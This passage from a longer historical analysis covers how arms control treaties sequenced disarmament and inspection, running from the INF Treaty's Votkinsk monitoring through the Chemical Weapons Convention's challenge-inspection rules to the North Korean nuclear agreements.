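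The disarmament deadlines did not depend on the inspectors' approval. A missile base counted as eliminated 60 days after its scheduled closing date even if nobody had inspected it, so neither side could hold up the schedule by declining to inspect. A dissatisfied side could raise the matter in a joint commission or leave the treaty on six months' notice. Unlike Baruch's plan and Gromyko's draft, the INF Treaty set dates for both disarmament and inspection, and the two overlapped almost from the start.

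The baseline inspections still came early enough to be useful, because inspectors checked the declared numbers within three months, before most of the missiles had been destroyed.

Inspectors at the destruction sites recorded the type and number of missiles. They checked that no instruments would collect test data while the rocket stages burned, and signed a written record with their hosts. Crews had to cut launchers in two at places that were not assembly joints, so nobody could bolt them back together. The treaty did not require either side to destroy its warheads. The owner could remove the nuclear device and the guidance parts before the missile arrived, which kept inspectors away from the most secret components.

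According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the Soviet Union had declared 1,836 missiles and the United States 859. By May 1991 they had destroyed 1,846 and 846 respectively, and later updates to the data account for the differences. The Soviet Union therefore gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The American plan of 1962 would have cut both sides by equal percentages, but Richter describes the INF method as reciprocity of results, in which reaching the same limits mattered more than the size of each side's cuts.

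Both sides had missiles to destroy and sites to show, so neither had to trade weapons for access, as in the examples of matched steps above. Each destroyed missiles and opened sites at the same time. The final step was also much less dangerous than the last step of general disarmament would be, because each side still had around 12,000 long-range warheads. A few hidden SS-20s would not have left the other side defenceless.

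### The factory in Votkinsk

The hardest place to inspect was a missile plant at Votkinsk, in central Russia. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked the same. Inspectors who opened every container would have learned a great deal about the SS-25. Instead, according to Coe and Vaynman, an X-ray device at the factory gate measured a missile's second stage, where the two types differed, while the container stayed closed. Up to 30 Americans could live there and watch the gate around the clock. Moscow later complained that the images were a few centimetres larger than the rules allowed, which suggests it took the limits seriously.

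The arrangement was formally equal, but American monitors checked a working missile factory. The United States had no comparable factory, so Soviet monitors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made motors for the Pershing II but no longer did.

The treaty also helped satellites count mobile missiles without inspectors visiting their bases. For up to three years, each side could ask the other to open the garage roofs at a base for long-range mobile missiles and bring the missiles into the open within six hours.

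### The American retreat

According to Coe and Vaynman, American negotiators had asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere" in the talks of 1980 to 1983. The National Security Archive dates the proposal to March 1987, when the American delegation added detailed inspection measures to its draft treaty. The Soviet Union accepted, which surprised the Americans. Yuli Vorontsov, the chief Soviet negotiator, pointed out that the American plan would send inspectors only to the gates of missile factories, while his government would let them inside.

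On 25 August 1987 the United States presented a much reduced verification plan. It kept surprise visits to suspicious sites but allowed far fewer of them, and it dropped the monitors at missile factories, though the final treaty restored them at Votkinsk and Magna. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, officials denied that they had softened their position and said that Gorbachev's agreement in July to eliminate all the missiles had made checking simpler. "It is easier to detect cheating if there are no missiles around, obviously", said a spokesman for the delegation.

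A total ban is easier to verify than a limit. If each side had kept 100 warheads, inspectors who found an SS-20 would have had to determine whether it was permitted. Under a total ban, any SS-20 is a violation. A state could still hide some, but it could not openly test them or train crews, which would make them harder to use.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger worried that Moscow would use inspection to acquire technology unrelated to the treaty. Inspectors might have learned about stealth aircraft, radar and industrial methods. The European countries where American missiles stood also had doubts. Officials in Washington called the broad version of inspection the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast-cereal factory. The CIA recommended doing without on-site inspection. In November, when the missile numbers were already settled, the United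 States was still trying to exclude some of its own sites from inspection.

The simpler ban and the fear of spying probably both influenced the August plan, but only the fear explains why Washington kept trying to protect particular sites. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials did not need to study closely what inspection would expose at home until Moscow agreed to it, because they had expected Moscow to refuse.

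### Explaining the Soviet change

Military parity between the superpowers probably made inspection more tolerable to Moscow, but it does not explain the timing. Kokeyev and Androsov thought the Soviet refusal of inspection was out of date once the two sides had reached rough parity, around 1970. Yet Moscow refused inspectors in the SALT talks and kept refusing them for another 16 years.

Economic pressure explains why Gorbachev wanted agreements. Anatoly Chernyaev, one of his advisers, wrote in his diary in January 1986 that the country had to free itself from the burden of the arms race. Moscow also accepted unequal cuts and their unwelcome political consequences, as we would expect if money was the main motive. But the burden had been growing under earlier leaders, who had refused inspection, and the INF Treaty saved little, at least compared with the halving of long-range forces that Gorbachev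 hoped would follow. Inspection also cost money. The American side alone expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

If Gorbachev's politics explain the change, it should have come soon after he took power, covered several subjects at once and gone ahead despite military resistance. The events fit this well. The Politburo overruled Akhromeyev on military exercises in 1986, and the next year Moscow accepted inspectors for missiles and challenge inspections for chemical weapons. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that the old secrecy had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". He meant weaknesses that threatened officials' careers more than the country's defences. Inspection also gave Gorbachev a way to see what his own military and arms industry were doing. His politics explain less well why the political leaders no longer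 feared spying. Coe and Vaynman report that several Soviet agencies had studied the question and concluded that the earlier fears were exaggerated.

The elimination of a whole class of missiles explains the treaty's milder inspection rules, and the X-ray device made the factory visits safer. Neither can have caused the Soviet Union to accept on-site inspection in the first place, because the Politburo accepted inspectors at military exercises before anyone had agreed to eliminate the missiles, and no special device protected its divisions from those inspectors.

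Vaynman (2026) offers a broader explanation in *Enemies in Agreement*, a study based on some 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She argues that political upheaval in a rival state makes agreements more likely because it leaves other governments less certain of that state's intentions. A government that is sure its rival will cheat will not sign an agreement, and one that trusts its rival may not need a formal one. A government that used to expect cheating and is now unsure may risk an agreement, but only with strict inspection.

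An example with invented numbers shows why. An agreement is worth 1 to a government if its rival complies, −2 if the rival cheats unnoticed, and −0.2 if inspectors catch the cheating. Inspectors always catch cheating, but inspection itself subtracts 0.3 for expense and lost secrets. Having no agreement is worth 0.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Value without inspectors | Value with inspectors |
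|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.7 | −0.38 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.58 |

At 90 per cent the government should sign nothing, and at 50 per cent it should sign only if the agreement provides for inspectors. Nobody has to believe that the rival has become trustworthy.

On this account, we would expect strict agreements at times of political change and doubt. Vaynman describes a meeting in a Miami hotel on 10 September 1987 at which Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Memoranda written in Moscow in late 1986 discussed Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the midterm elections.

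Vaynman's argument explains American behaviour better than Soviet behaviour. The United States had always wanted inspectors, and doubt about Gorbachev gave it a reason to try an agreement. Vaynman concedes that precise accounts of the Soviet side are scarce. In his memorandum, Yakovlev presents Reagan's weakness as a reason to make a bold offer quickly, and the National Security Archive's summary mentions no new doubt about whether the United States would cheat. The Soviet Union also changed leaders in 1982 and 1984 without any agreement on these missiles. Those cases do not refute a claim about averages, but they suggest that Gorbachev himself mattered, as well as the change of leader.

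Gorbachev's politics therefore seem to best explain when Moscow changed its mind. Parity had lowered the risk before he took office, and the economic burden and the Pershing II, which he called "a gun pressed to our temple", gave him reasons to make a deal.

### After the inspectors left

The treaty had no end date, but its inspections stopped in May 2001, after 13 years. Gottemoeller, in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, recalls that after 2010 the United States learned of a new Russian ground-launched missile, the 9M729, whose range broke the treaty. She was a senior American arms control official at the time and raised it with Russian counterparts more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016, but they would not acknowledge it existed. Russia later admitted that the missile existed but denied that it violated the treaty. President Trump announced the American withdrawal in October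 2018, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

Gottemoeller argues that the treaty was vulnerable to violation without on-site inspections. This is plausible, but the old inspections might not have caught the 9M729. Short-notice teams could visit only listed bases and support sites, not missile factories, and the permanent American monitors watched a single plant. Inspectors would have had a better chance if the treaty had let them visit any suspected factory, but the United States had decided in August 1987 that it did not want its own factories open to such visits.

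Both sides destroyed the missiles on schedule and inspectors confirmed it, so the violation does not show that the order of steps in 1988 was wrong. The weakness was that the negotiators let inspections become less frequent over time and then end, although the ban on building new missiles was permanent and Russia could still make them.

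## How the Chemical Weapons Convention ordered destruction and inspection

Unlike the INF Treaty, which bound two governments that both had missiles to destroy, a ban on chemical weapons had to bind countries with large stocks, small stocks and none. It also had to cover an industry that makes pesticides from some of the same ingredients as nerve gas. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body of about forty states in Geneva, worked on the ban throughout the 1980s. It agreed on a draft of nearly 200 pages in August 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Decades, Accord Reached on Chemical Arms Draft Treaty* (1992). The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997.

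The negotiators had to decide how freely inspectors could search for hidden weapons, and how to destroy the stockpiles without leaving one country defenceless against another during the process.

### The open invitation

In April 1984 Vice-President George Bush took an American draft treaty to Geneva. Under what the Americans called an "open invitation", any party could request an inspection of another's government facilities on 48 hours' notice, and the host could not refuse. But according to Bernauer's guide to the talks, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a panel of five countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, would have had to start each inspection. A separate article let hosts refuse inspections of private plants, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches.

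The Soviet Union dismissed the draft immediately, according to FAS. Its main complaint was that the Soviet state owned every factory, so the open invitation would have covered its whole economy while American chemical companies could refuse inspection. A Soviet account held by the Marxists Internet Archive says that a journalist raised this with a State Department spokesman the day after Bush's speech and got no coherent answer. The complaint was fair, and in April 1986 the United States extended the obligation to private plants that supplied its government. Moscow wanted it to cover all private plants, including those that American companies owned abroad.

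The two sides also disagreed about when a state should reveal where its chemical weapons were. Western governments wanted the locations within 30 days of the treaty taking effect. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to withhold them until just before the weapons were destroyed, since an enemy that knows where a depot is can bomb it. Moscow had already agreed in 1982 to let inspectors watch the destruction.

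Soviet policy then changed quickly. In January 1986 Gorbachev agreed to declare stocks within 30 days, and by the end of 1987 only France officially objected to giving their locations. In 1987 Moscow also accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms* reported that Moscow admitted for the first time that year that it had chemical weapons, and sent scientists to an American depot in Utah. Moscow had turned down a 1983 invitation to visit the depot because it did not want to reciprocate.

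### Practice inspections and American second thoughts

Once Moscow had agreed, Western governments had to consider being inspected themselves. Somebody could hide gas shells in almost any building, so a challenge inspector might ask to enter a nuclear weapons plant or an intelligence headquarters. In December 1987 FAS listed the threat to military secrecy among the main problems negotiators still had to solve.

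Britain inspected its own military sites to find out whether it could prove that a sensitive site held no chemical weapons without revealing the site's other secrets. In June 1989 a minister told Parliament that he had tabled a paper in Geneva on a programme of trial inspections (Hansard, 1989). By November 1990 the Ministry of Defence had carried out six practice challenge inspections over two years (Hansard, 1990). Britain sent the other delegations a 25-page analysis of the results, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (United Kingdom, 1990), and argued for managed access, under which a host that hides unrelated secrets has to find another way to settle the inspectors' doubts.

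Five years after proposing challenge inspections, the United States still could not settle its own position on how they should work. In July 1991 it joined Britain, Australia and Japan in a proposal that gave the host more time and more control over what inspectors saw, repeating its 1987 retreat over missile factories. It retreated further after the treaty was complete, with a 1998 law that put the convention into effect but lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, and a government that wanted to keep inspectors out could point to the American example.

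### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) gives every member the right to request a search of any place under another member's control. The request must name the suspected violation and give the evidence for it.

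The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members (31) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. Under the American draft of 1984, by contrast, no inspection could start until the five-country panel acted.

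The remaining time limits are in Part X of the Verification Annex, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| Hour 0 | The team arrives at an airport or other point of entry, with no nationals of the accuser or the accused |
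| By hour 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| By hour 24 | The host accepts the boundary that the accuser drew around the site, or proposes another that contains all of it |
| By hour 36 | The host has taken the team to the boundary |
| By hour 108 | The host lets the team inside, whether or not they have agreed on the boundary |
| Up to 84 hours after that | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

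A host that uses all the time allowed can keep inspectors out of the buildings for five days after it learns where they are going. Once inspectors reach the site's boundary, they can take air and soil samples in a strip 50 metres wide around it, photograph the exits and check vehicles leaving the site. They may not search people or private cars, so someone could drive away with a box of documents, but could hardly remove a large number of artillery shells this way.

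A five-day delay is probably tolerable for chemical weapons because they leave traces. In 1992 human rights investigators collected soil from bomb craters in a Kurdish village that Iraqi aircraft had attacked four years earlier, and British government chemists found the remains of mustard gas and sarin in it. A host that moved its weapons out would still have to clean the floors, drains and ground. The same delay would be far too long for evidence held in a computer file.

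Inside the boundary, the host may remove papers, switch off computers and cover equipment. If inspectors suspect that an aircraft factory is storing nerve gas, the managers can drape a secret aircraft and lift one corner of the cover to show that there are no shells beneath. They can insist that the inspectors' instruments report only whether listed chemicals are present, so a spy would learn nothing about the paint or the fuel. They can also ask inspectors to choose a share of the buildings at random. If inspectors may enter ten of a site's 40 buildings, their chance of entering one that holds gas is 25 per cent if the gas is in a single building and 78 per cent if it is in five.

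The rules oblige the host to make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is innocent, and forbid it to use secrecy to conceal a violation. A dishonest host will claim innocence and conceal violations anyway. But inspectors must report how much access they got, so a government that blocks them gives its accusers a written record of the obstruction. Managed access fits the recommendation drawn from Coe and Vaynman's model, since it narrows what inspectors learn towards the one fact they came to establish.

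### Small stocks and large ones

All the negotiators in Geneva agreed that no country should become less safe while the owners of chemical weapons destroyed them. But Russia eventually declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000, while a smaller power that wanted a deterrent might have had one or two thousand. France argued that if every owner destroyed the same quantity each year, the large stocks would remain a military threat until late in the process, long after the small ones were gone.

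France's first remedy, in 1985, was to divide the ten-year destruction period into three stages, none of which would begin until every owner had finished the one before. The largest owners would come down to parity after five years, and all owners could keep a militarily useful stock until the eighth. In 1987 France went further and proposed that any member could keep or build a "security stock" of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes. Each member would make its stock at one inspected plant, could store it at undeclared places, and would have to destroy it in the last two years. France thought such stocks would deter cheating and persuade nervous governments to join.

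Almost every other delegation objected, and France withdrew its proposal. The plan would have let countries without chemical weapons acquire them legally under a treaty that banned them. Undeclared storage would also have made cheating easier to explain away, because inspectors who found hidden gas would have had to work out whether it was a permitted security stock.

West Germany and Italy suggested that the largest owners cut their stocks to an agreed level within five years, before the others started. This addressed the French concern without creating any new weapons, but the two largest owners did not support it and preferred to bring all stocks to an equal level by the eighth year.

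To bring stocks to an equal level, negotiators also had to find a way to compare them. A tonne of nerve agent can kill many more people than a tonne of mustard gas, which mainly burns the skin, eyes and lungs. China proposed multiplying weight by toxicity, and Belgium proposed converting the lethal agents into their equivalent in mustard gas. If a nerve agent were 20 times as toxic as mustard gas, 100 tonnes of it would count as 2,000 tonnes. Mongolia objected that this was too complicated and wanted to compare plain weights within broad categories.

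### The last 2 per cent

Bush, by then president, made his own proposal at the United Nations on 25 September 1989. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union would destroy more than 80 per cent of their stocks before a worldwide treaty existed, and 98 per cent within eight years after the treaty took effect. They would destroy the last 2 per cent by the tenth year, but only if every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. Bernauer put this remainder at 500 to 800 tonnes.

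The Soviet Union welcomed the cuts and offered to destroy everything, but rejected the condition. Washington replied that other states would have less reason to join if the two biggest owners disarmed completely before they did. But the condition would also have discouraged joining, because a single holdout could have kept the American stock in existence, and that stock would have given the holdout an excuse to stay out. Nobody had defined a "capable" state either, and a country with a modern pesticide industry might qualify. Like Baruch's "effective" control, the condition let the leading side decide when to disarm.

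In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a bilateral agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. They left the inspection procedures to talks due to finish by the end of that year, but the talks missed the deadline and the agreement never took effect. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* attributes this to the turmoil in the Soviet Union and the approach of the worldwide treaty, which would have stricter rules. Even so, the episode counts against agreeing on destruction before working out the checks, because the agreement failed although both governments wanted to be rid of old and dangerous stocks.

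Bush gave up the 2 per cent condition on 13 May 1991. In *Statement on Chemical Weapons*, Bush (1991) said the Gulf war had shown that unscrupulous regimes would threaten innocent people with chemical weapons as long as the weapons existed. He promised that the United States would never use them, even in retaliation, once the treaty was in force. The Los Angeles Times (1991) called this a major shift, because officials had refused during the war to say whether they would respond to an Iraqi gas attack with chemical weapons.

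The war can be read as a reason to keep a chemical reserve or to give it up. It showed that a hostile state outside the treaty might have chemical weapons, but also that the United States could defeat such a state without using any. Washington could give up all its chemical weapons because it had a powerful air force and thousands of nuclear warheads.

### The agreed schedule

FAS's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV* reproduces the final order of destruction from Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex. This order covers the most dangerous agents, such as nerve and mustard gas. Members must destroy less dangerous chemicals and unfilled munitions sooner, in equal yearly amounts within five years. The last two columns show how much a country with Russia's stock and a hypothetical one with 1,500 tonnes would have left under the schedule.

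| Years after the convention takes effect | Share destroyed | Left of 40,000 tonnes | Left of 1,500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 39,600 | 1,485 |
| 5 | 20% | 32,000 | 1,200 |
| 7 | 45% | 22,000 | 825 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The annex describes this as "levelling out", but the percentages apply to each country's own stock, so the larger country has about 27 times as much as the smaller one until the final stage. After seven years the smaller country has less than the minimum that France had considered militarily useful, while the larger one still has 22,000 tonnes. Under this schedule the negotiators did not have to compare one country's nerve gas with another's mustard gas, but the danger that France had described remained.

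The danger mattered less than France had expected. France itself declared no stockpile when the convention took effect. The clearest test was South Korea, which finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2008, though it has never publicly confirmed that it had them. North Korea, which has not joined the convention, kept its stockpile, probably thousands of tonnes. South Korea was willing to disarm alone, presumably because it had a strong army and an American ally.

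The destruction steps also grow, from 1 per cent of the stockpile to 19, then 25, then 55. In the earlier model of small steps, this is the worst arrangement, because the largest concession comes when there is least to gain by making it. The negotiators had practical reasons for it, since owners needed years to build plants that could destroy nerve gas safely, and the annex mentions the need to gain experience. The arrangement was tolerable because the owners did not much want to keep the weapons.

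Inspection began long before most of the destruction. Members had to declare every depot within 30 days, and inspectors promptly counted the contents and monitored them until they were gone. To address stalling, the 1989 draft provided that if a host had not agreed on the detailed monitoring arrangements for a depot in time, inspectors would live there until it did. For declared stocks, the convention came close to inspection first. Russia's depots were open to inspectors for about five years before Russia had destroyed the first 1 per cent of its stockpile.

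### Late, but finished

A member could ask for more time, but the deadline could never be later than 15 years after the convention took effect. The two largest owners, Russia and the United States, needed much longer. The Soviet Union had no plant for destroying chemical weapons in 1989, and Russia later built its plants slowly and with foreign money. It reached the 1 per cent mark in 2003, three years late. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the older American stock by 1997, but people living near the depots fought plans to burn the gas, and engineers at four of the nine sites neutralised it with water or chemicals instead.

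In 2006 the members extended the American and Russian deadlines to April 2012, the latest date the treaty allowed. By then the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stock and Russia a little over 60. The members had already decided, with Iran voting against, that both countries should continue destruction past the deadline under closer reporting. Russia finished destroying its declared stock on 27 September 2017. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, 26 years after the start of a schedule that was meant to take ten.

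Russia and the United States each missed deadlines for destroying their chemical weapons, but neither stopped, even though matched steps are supposed to break down when one side falls behind and gives the other a reason to stop. The United States still had chemical weapons for nearly six years after Russia's declared stock was gone, and Russia complained but stayed in the treaty. Inspectors could see that engineering problems and local politics were causing the American delay, and the remaining gas was old, leaking in places and of little military use. A similar delay over nuclear weapons would have been far more dangerous.

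### Weapons that nobody declared

The destruction schedule covers only the weapons a government declares. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed and Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The convention allows challenge inspections to look for undeclared weapons, but Britain asked the OPCW only to confirm the poison's identity. In October 2021, after the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 members sent Russia written questions under Article IX, which requires an answer within ten days, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

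No member appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. To request one, Britain would have needed to know which building to search, and Russia might have responded by demanding a tour of Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory. An accuser also risks embarrassment. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a site violates the convention, and inspectors would find proof in half the cases where it is right. It has a 40 per cent chance of vindication and a 60 per cent chance of a report that found nothing, which the accused would quote for years. The council can also consider making the accuser pay some of the cost if it decides that the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

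The right to request an inspection may still deter cheating, because a government that hides weapons cannot be sure that nobody will use it. But the deterrent effect must weaken with every year that passes without a request. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* argued that inspectors could never catch a violator who was serious about hiding, since many of the chemicals are also used in fertilisers and pesticides. This overstates the difficulty, because traces last a long time, but inspectors can find them only at places they visit.

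Syria was a harder case. It joined the convention on 14 September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed many hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. During the civil war, an international operation shipped them abroad by mid-2014 and then destroyed them, far faster than the standard schedule. But President Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons. Inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and in 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights. In 2023 the OPCW still could not call the declaration accurate and complete, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

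Even in Syria, nobody requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW already had a team there that could ask questions and visit sites, but it depended on Assad's government for access and answers, much as the inspectors in Iraq had depended on Saddam's. Removing the 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals was still worthwhile, because they could have killed a great many people. It also relieved pressure on Assad. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* argues that the operation left part of the programme outside international oversight.

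Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. A year later, a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 sites might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons program, in addition to the 26 it had declared (United Nations, *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*). In May 2026 OPCW experts found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs (Guldogan, 2026, *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy*). In June Syria added those weapons, a production plant and two storage sites to its declaration, and on 9 July the OPCW restored its voting rights (Euronews, 2026, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*).

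In August inspectors confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction there since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Defence24 reports that the bombs were empty and that the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 questions it had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014. It adds that the other 19 might involve substantial quantities of agents and munitions.

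As in South Africa, inspectors in Syria made progress once the government wanted them to succeed, but Syria's records are much worse. The foreign minister said in October that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed some of them. In early November, 13 years after Syria had promised to declare everything within weeks, an OPCW team found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

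## Do matched steps hold? North Korea and Iran

The Chemical Weapons Convention survived its missed deadlines partly because its largest members no longer much wanted the weapons. North Korea and Iran, by contrast, valued their nuclear programs. Since 1994 the United States and its partners have offered each country fuel, money or sanctions relief in return for nuclear limits and inspection, and have divided the exchange into steps.

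The United States was the leading side in these deals, but unlike in 1946, it did not offer to give up weapons. The lagging side was to limit its nuclear programme and admit inspectors in return for benefits that Washington could later withhold. The United States risked rewarding limits that a hidden programme made worthless. North Korea and Iran risked giving up their best bargaining chip and then losing the benefits or being attacked.

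### The Agreed Framework

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under the treaty until 1992. The inspectors' analysis soon suggested that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended that decision in June. In May 1994 it hastily unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, in a way that kept inspectors from working out how much plutonium earlier fuel might have yielded.

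Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and calmed the crisis. On 21 October the two governments signed the *Agreed Framework* (1994), which set out the following order.

| Time | North Korea | United States and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freezes its reactor, its plutonium plant and work on two larger reactors, with IAEA monitors present | President Clinton has already given a written assurance about new reactors |
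| Within three months | Keeps the freeze | Start delivering heavy fuel oil |
| Each year after that | Keeps the freeze | Deliver 500,000 tonnes of oil (150,000 in the first year) |
| When a significant part of the new reactors is built | Lets the IAEA establish how much plutonium it has made | Deliver key nuclear components afterwards |
| When the new reactors are finished (target 2003) | Finishes dismantling the old plants | Oil deliveries have ended |

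The new reactors were a light-water type, which is less useful for making bombs. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), would build them, mostly with South Korean money.

The negotiators put the freeze first and postponed inspections of North Korea's past plutonium production. That was a reasonable choice, because the larger reactors could eventually have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, while American analysts thought the undeclared plutonium was enough for one or two. But the NPT already required North Korea to accept those inspections, so the framework partly rewarded it for complying late.

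The first steps worked. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon from late 1994 and confirmed that the plants were idle. The United States paid for the oil, though deliveries often ran late because Congress disliked the expense. Manyin and Nikitin (2014), in *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, put total American spending on KEDO at just over $400 million, including $9.5 million in 1995 and $90.5 million in 2002.

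One inspection took place outside the schedule. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that a tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri hid a nuclear plant. North Korea at first wanted $300 million for a visit, then allowed one in May 1999, when the Americans found empty tunnels. The United States denied paying for access, but by Manyin and Nikitin's figures it sent more food that year than in any other, about 695,000 tonnes. The two sides could evidently negotiate a single inspection, but on terms that neither would have wanted to accept often.

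### Two clocks

The construction schedule was the framework's weak point. KEDO poured the first concrete for a reactor in August 2002, only a year before the target date for finishing the project. The first key components were due in mid-2005. The IAEA had estimated in September 2000 that checking North Korea's original declaration would take three to four years. To finish before the components arrived, inspectors would have had to start between mid-2001 and mid-2002.

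The Bush administration therefore wanted inspections to begin immediately. North Korea refused to discuss a programme of work and complained that the reactors were years late. Both positions had some basis in the framework's text, which specified when North Korea had to be in full compliance but not when inspections should start. In April 2002, according to a timeline republished by Brewminate, a history website, Bush declined to certify that North Korea was complying with the framework, citing a rocket test and missile-related transfers to Iran.

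The two governments never had to settle the question. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, an alternative to plutonium for making a bomb. North Korea later denied having admitted it. The programme did exist, and monitors at Yongbyon could not have detected it, because they watched only the frozen plutonium plants.

KEDO's board decided in November to stop the oil, starting with the December shipment. North Korea lifted the freeze on 12 December, began cutting the IAEA's seals ten days later and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. In January it left the NPT. The spent fuel from 1994 was still stored at Yongbyon, and in 2003 North Korea extracted enough plutonium from it for several bombs.

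North Korea broke the bargain first, by starting a second route to the bomb while accepting oil in return for closing the first. Stopping the oil was the obvious response under matched steps, and continuing it would have rewarded cheating. But Washington then lost a working limit on the plutonium, which was ready to extract, while the uranium programme was probably years from producing a bomb. The freeze still had one lasting effect, because the two larger reactors decayed so badly during the eight idle years that North Korea never finished them.

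### "Action for action"

In August 2003 China began hosting the Six-Party Talks, which also included the United States, both Koreas, Japan and Russia. A joint statement on 19 September 2005 committed North Korea to abandoning its nuclear weapons and programmes, and the other parties to providing aid and improving relations. All six agreed to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action".

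The formula did not specify which action came first, and the parties disagreed about it within a day. The statement promised to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time". North Korea said it would dismantle nothing until it had the reactor, and the United States said it would discuss one only after North Korea had disarmed. That month the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea, and about $25 million in North Korean funds was then frozen. North Korea stayed away from the talks and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

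The agreement of 13 February 2007 was more specific. North Korea would shut down Yongbyon and readmit IAEA monitors within 60 days, in return for 50,000 tonnes of oil. It would get up to 950,000 tonnes more in the next phase for declaring its programmes and disabling its plants. Washington had also agreed to release the money in Macau, but few banks would handle the transfer, and North Korea waited for the money before shutting down Yongbyon. The monitors confirmed the shutdown of five facilities only in July.

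A further agreement in October 2007 set 31 December as the deadline for the declaration and for disabling three main plants. Disabling was a step between a freeze and destruction. Workers removed important parts and stored them, so that a restart would take about a year. In return, the United States would move to take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, in parallel with North Korea's actions.

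### The verification protocol

North Korea delivered its declaration in June 2008, six months late. The declaration covered plutonium but left out the number of weapons. North Korea addressed uranium enrichment only in a side document, in which it admitted nothing. Bush notified Congress that he would remove North Korea from the terrorism list, which he could do from 11 August. The day after the declaration, North Korea blew up Yongbyon's cooling tower in front of television cameras.

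In August, North Korea was still on the list. The United States now wanted a written protocol first, which would let inspectors take samples and visit undeclared sites. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had acknowledged in June that Washington was moving verification from the third phase to the second. North Korea objected that the October agreement did not mention this condition. It stopped disabling its plants and had the IAEA remove its seals from the plutonium plant.

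Christopher Hill, the American negotiator, went to Pyongyang in October 2008. Washington then said North Korea had agreed to sampling, and removed the country from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. In November North Korea said it had agreed only to visits, documents and interviews. The parties met in Beijing in December but could not agree on a verification protocol. By then, the Congressional Research Service (2008) reported, the United States had delivered all 200,000 tonnes of oil it had promised, while other countries seemed to be adjusting their shipments to North Korea's progress.

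North Korea launched a long-range rocket in April 2009, and the UN Security Council condemned the launch. The inspectors left on 16 April, and North Korea tested a second bomb in May. It said it would never return to the talks and was no longer bound by the agreements reached there, according to the *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy*.

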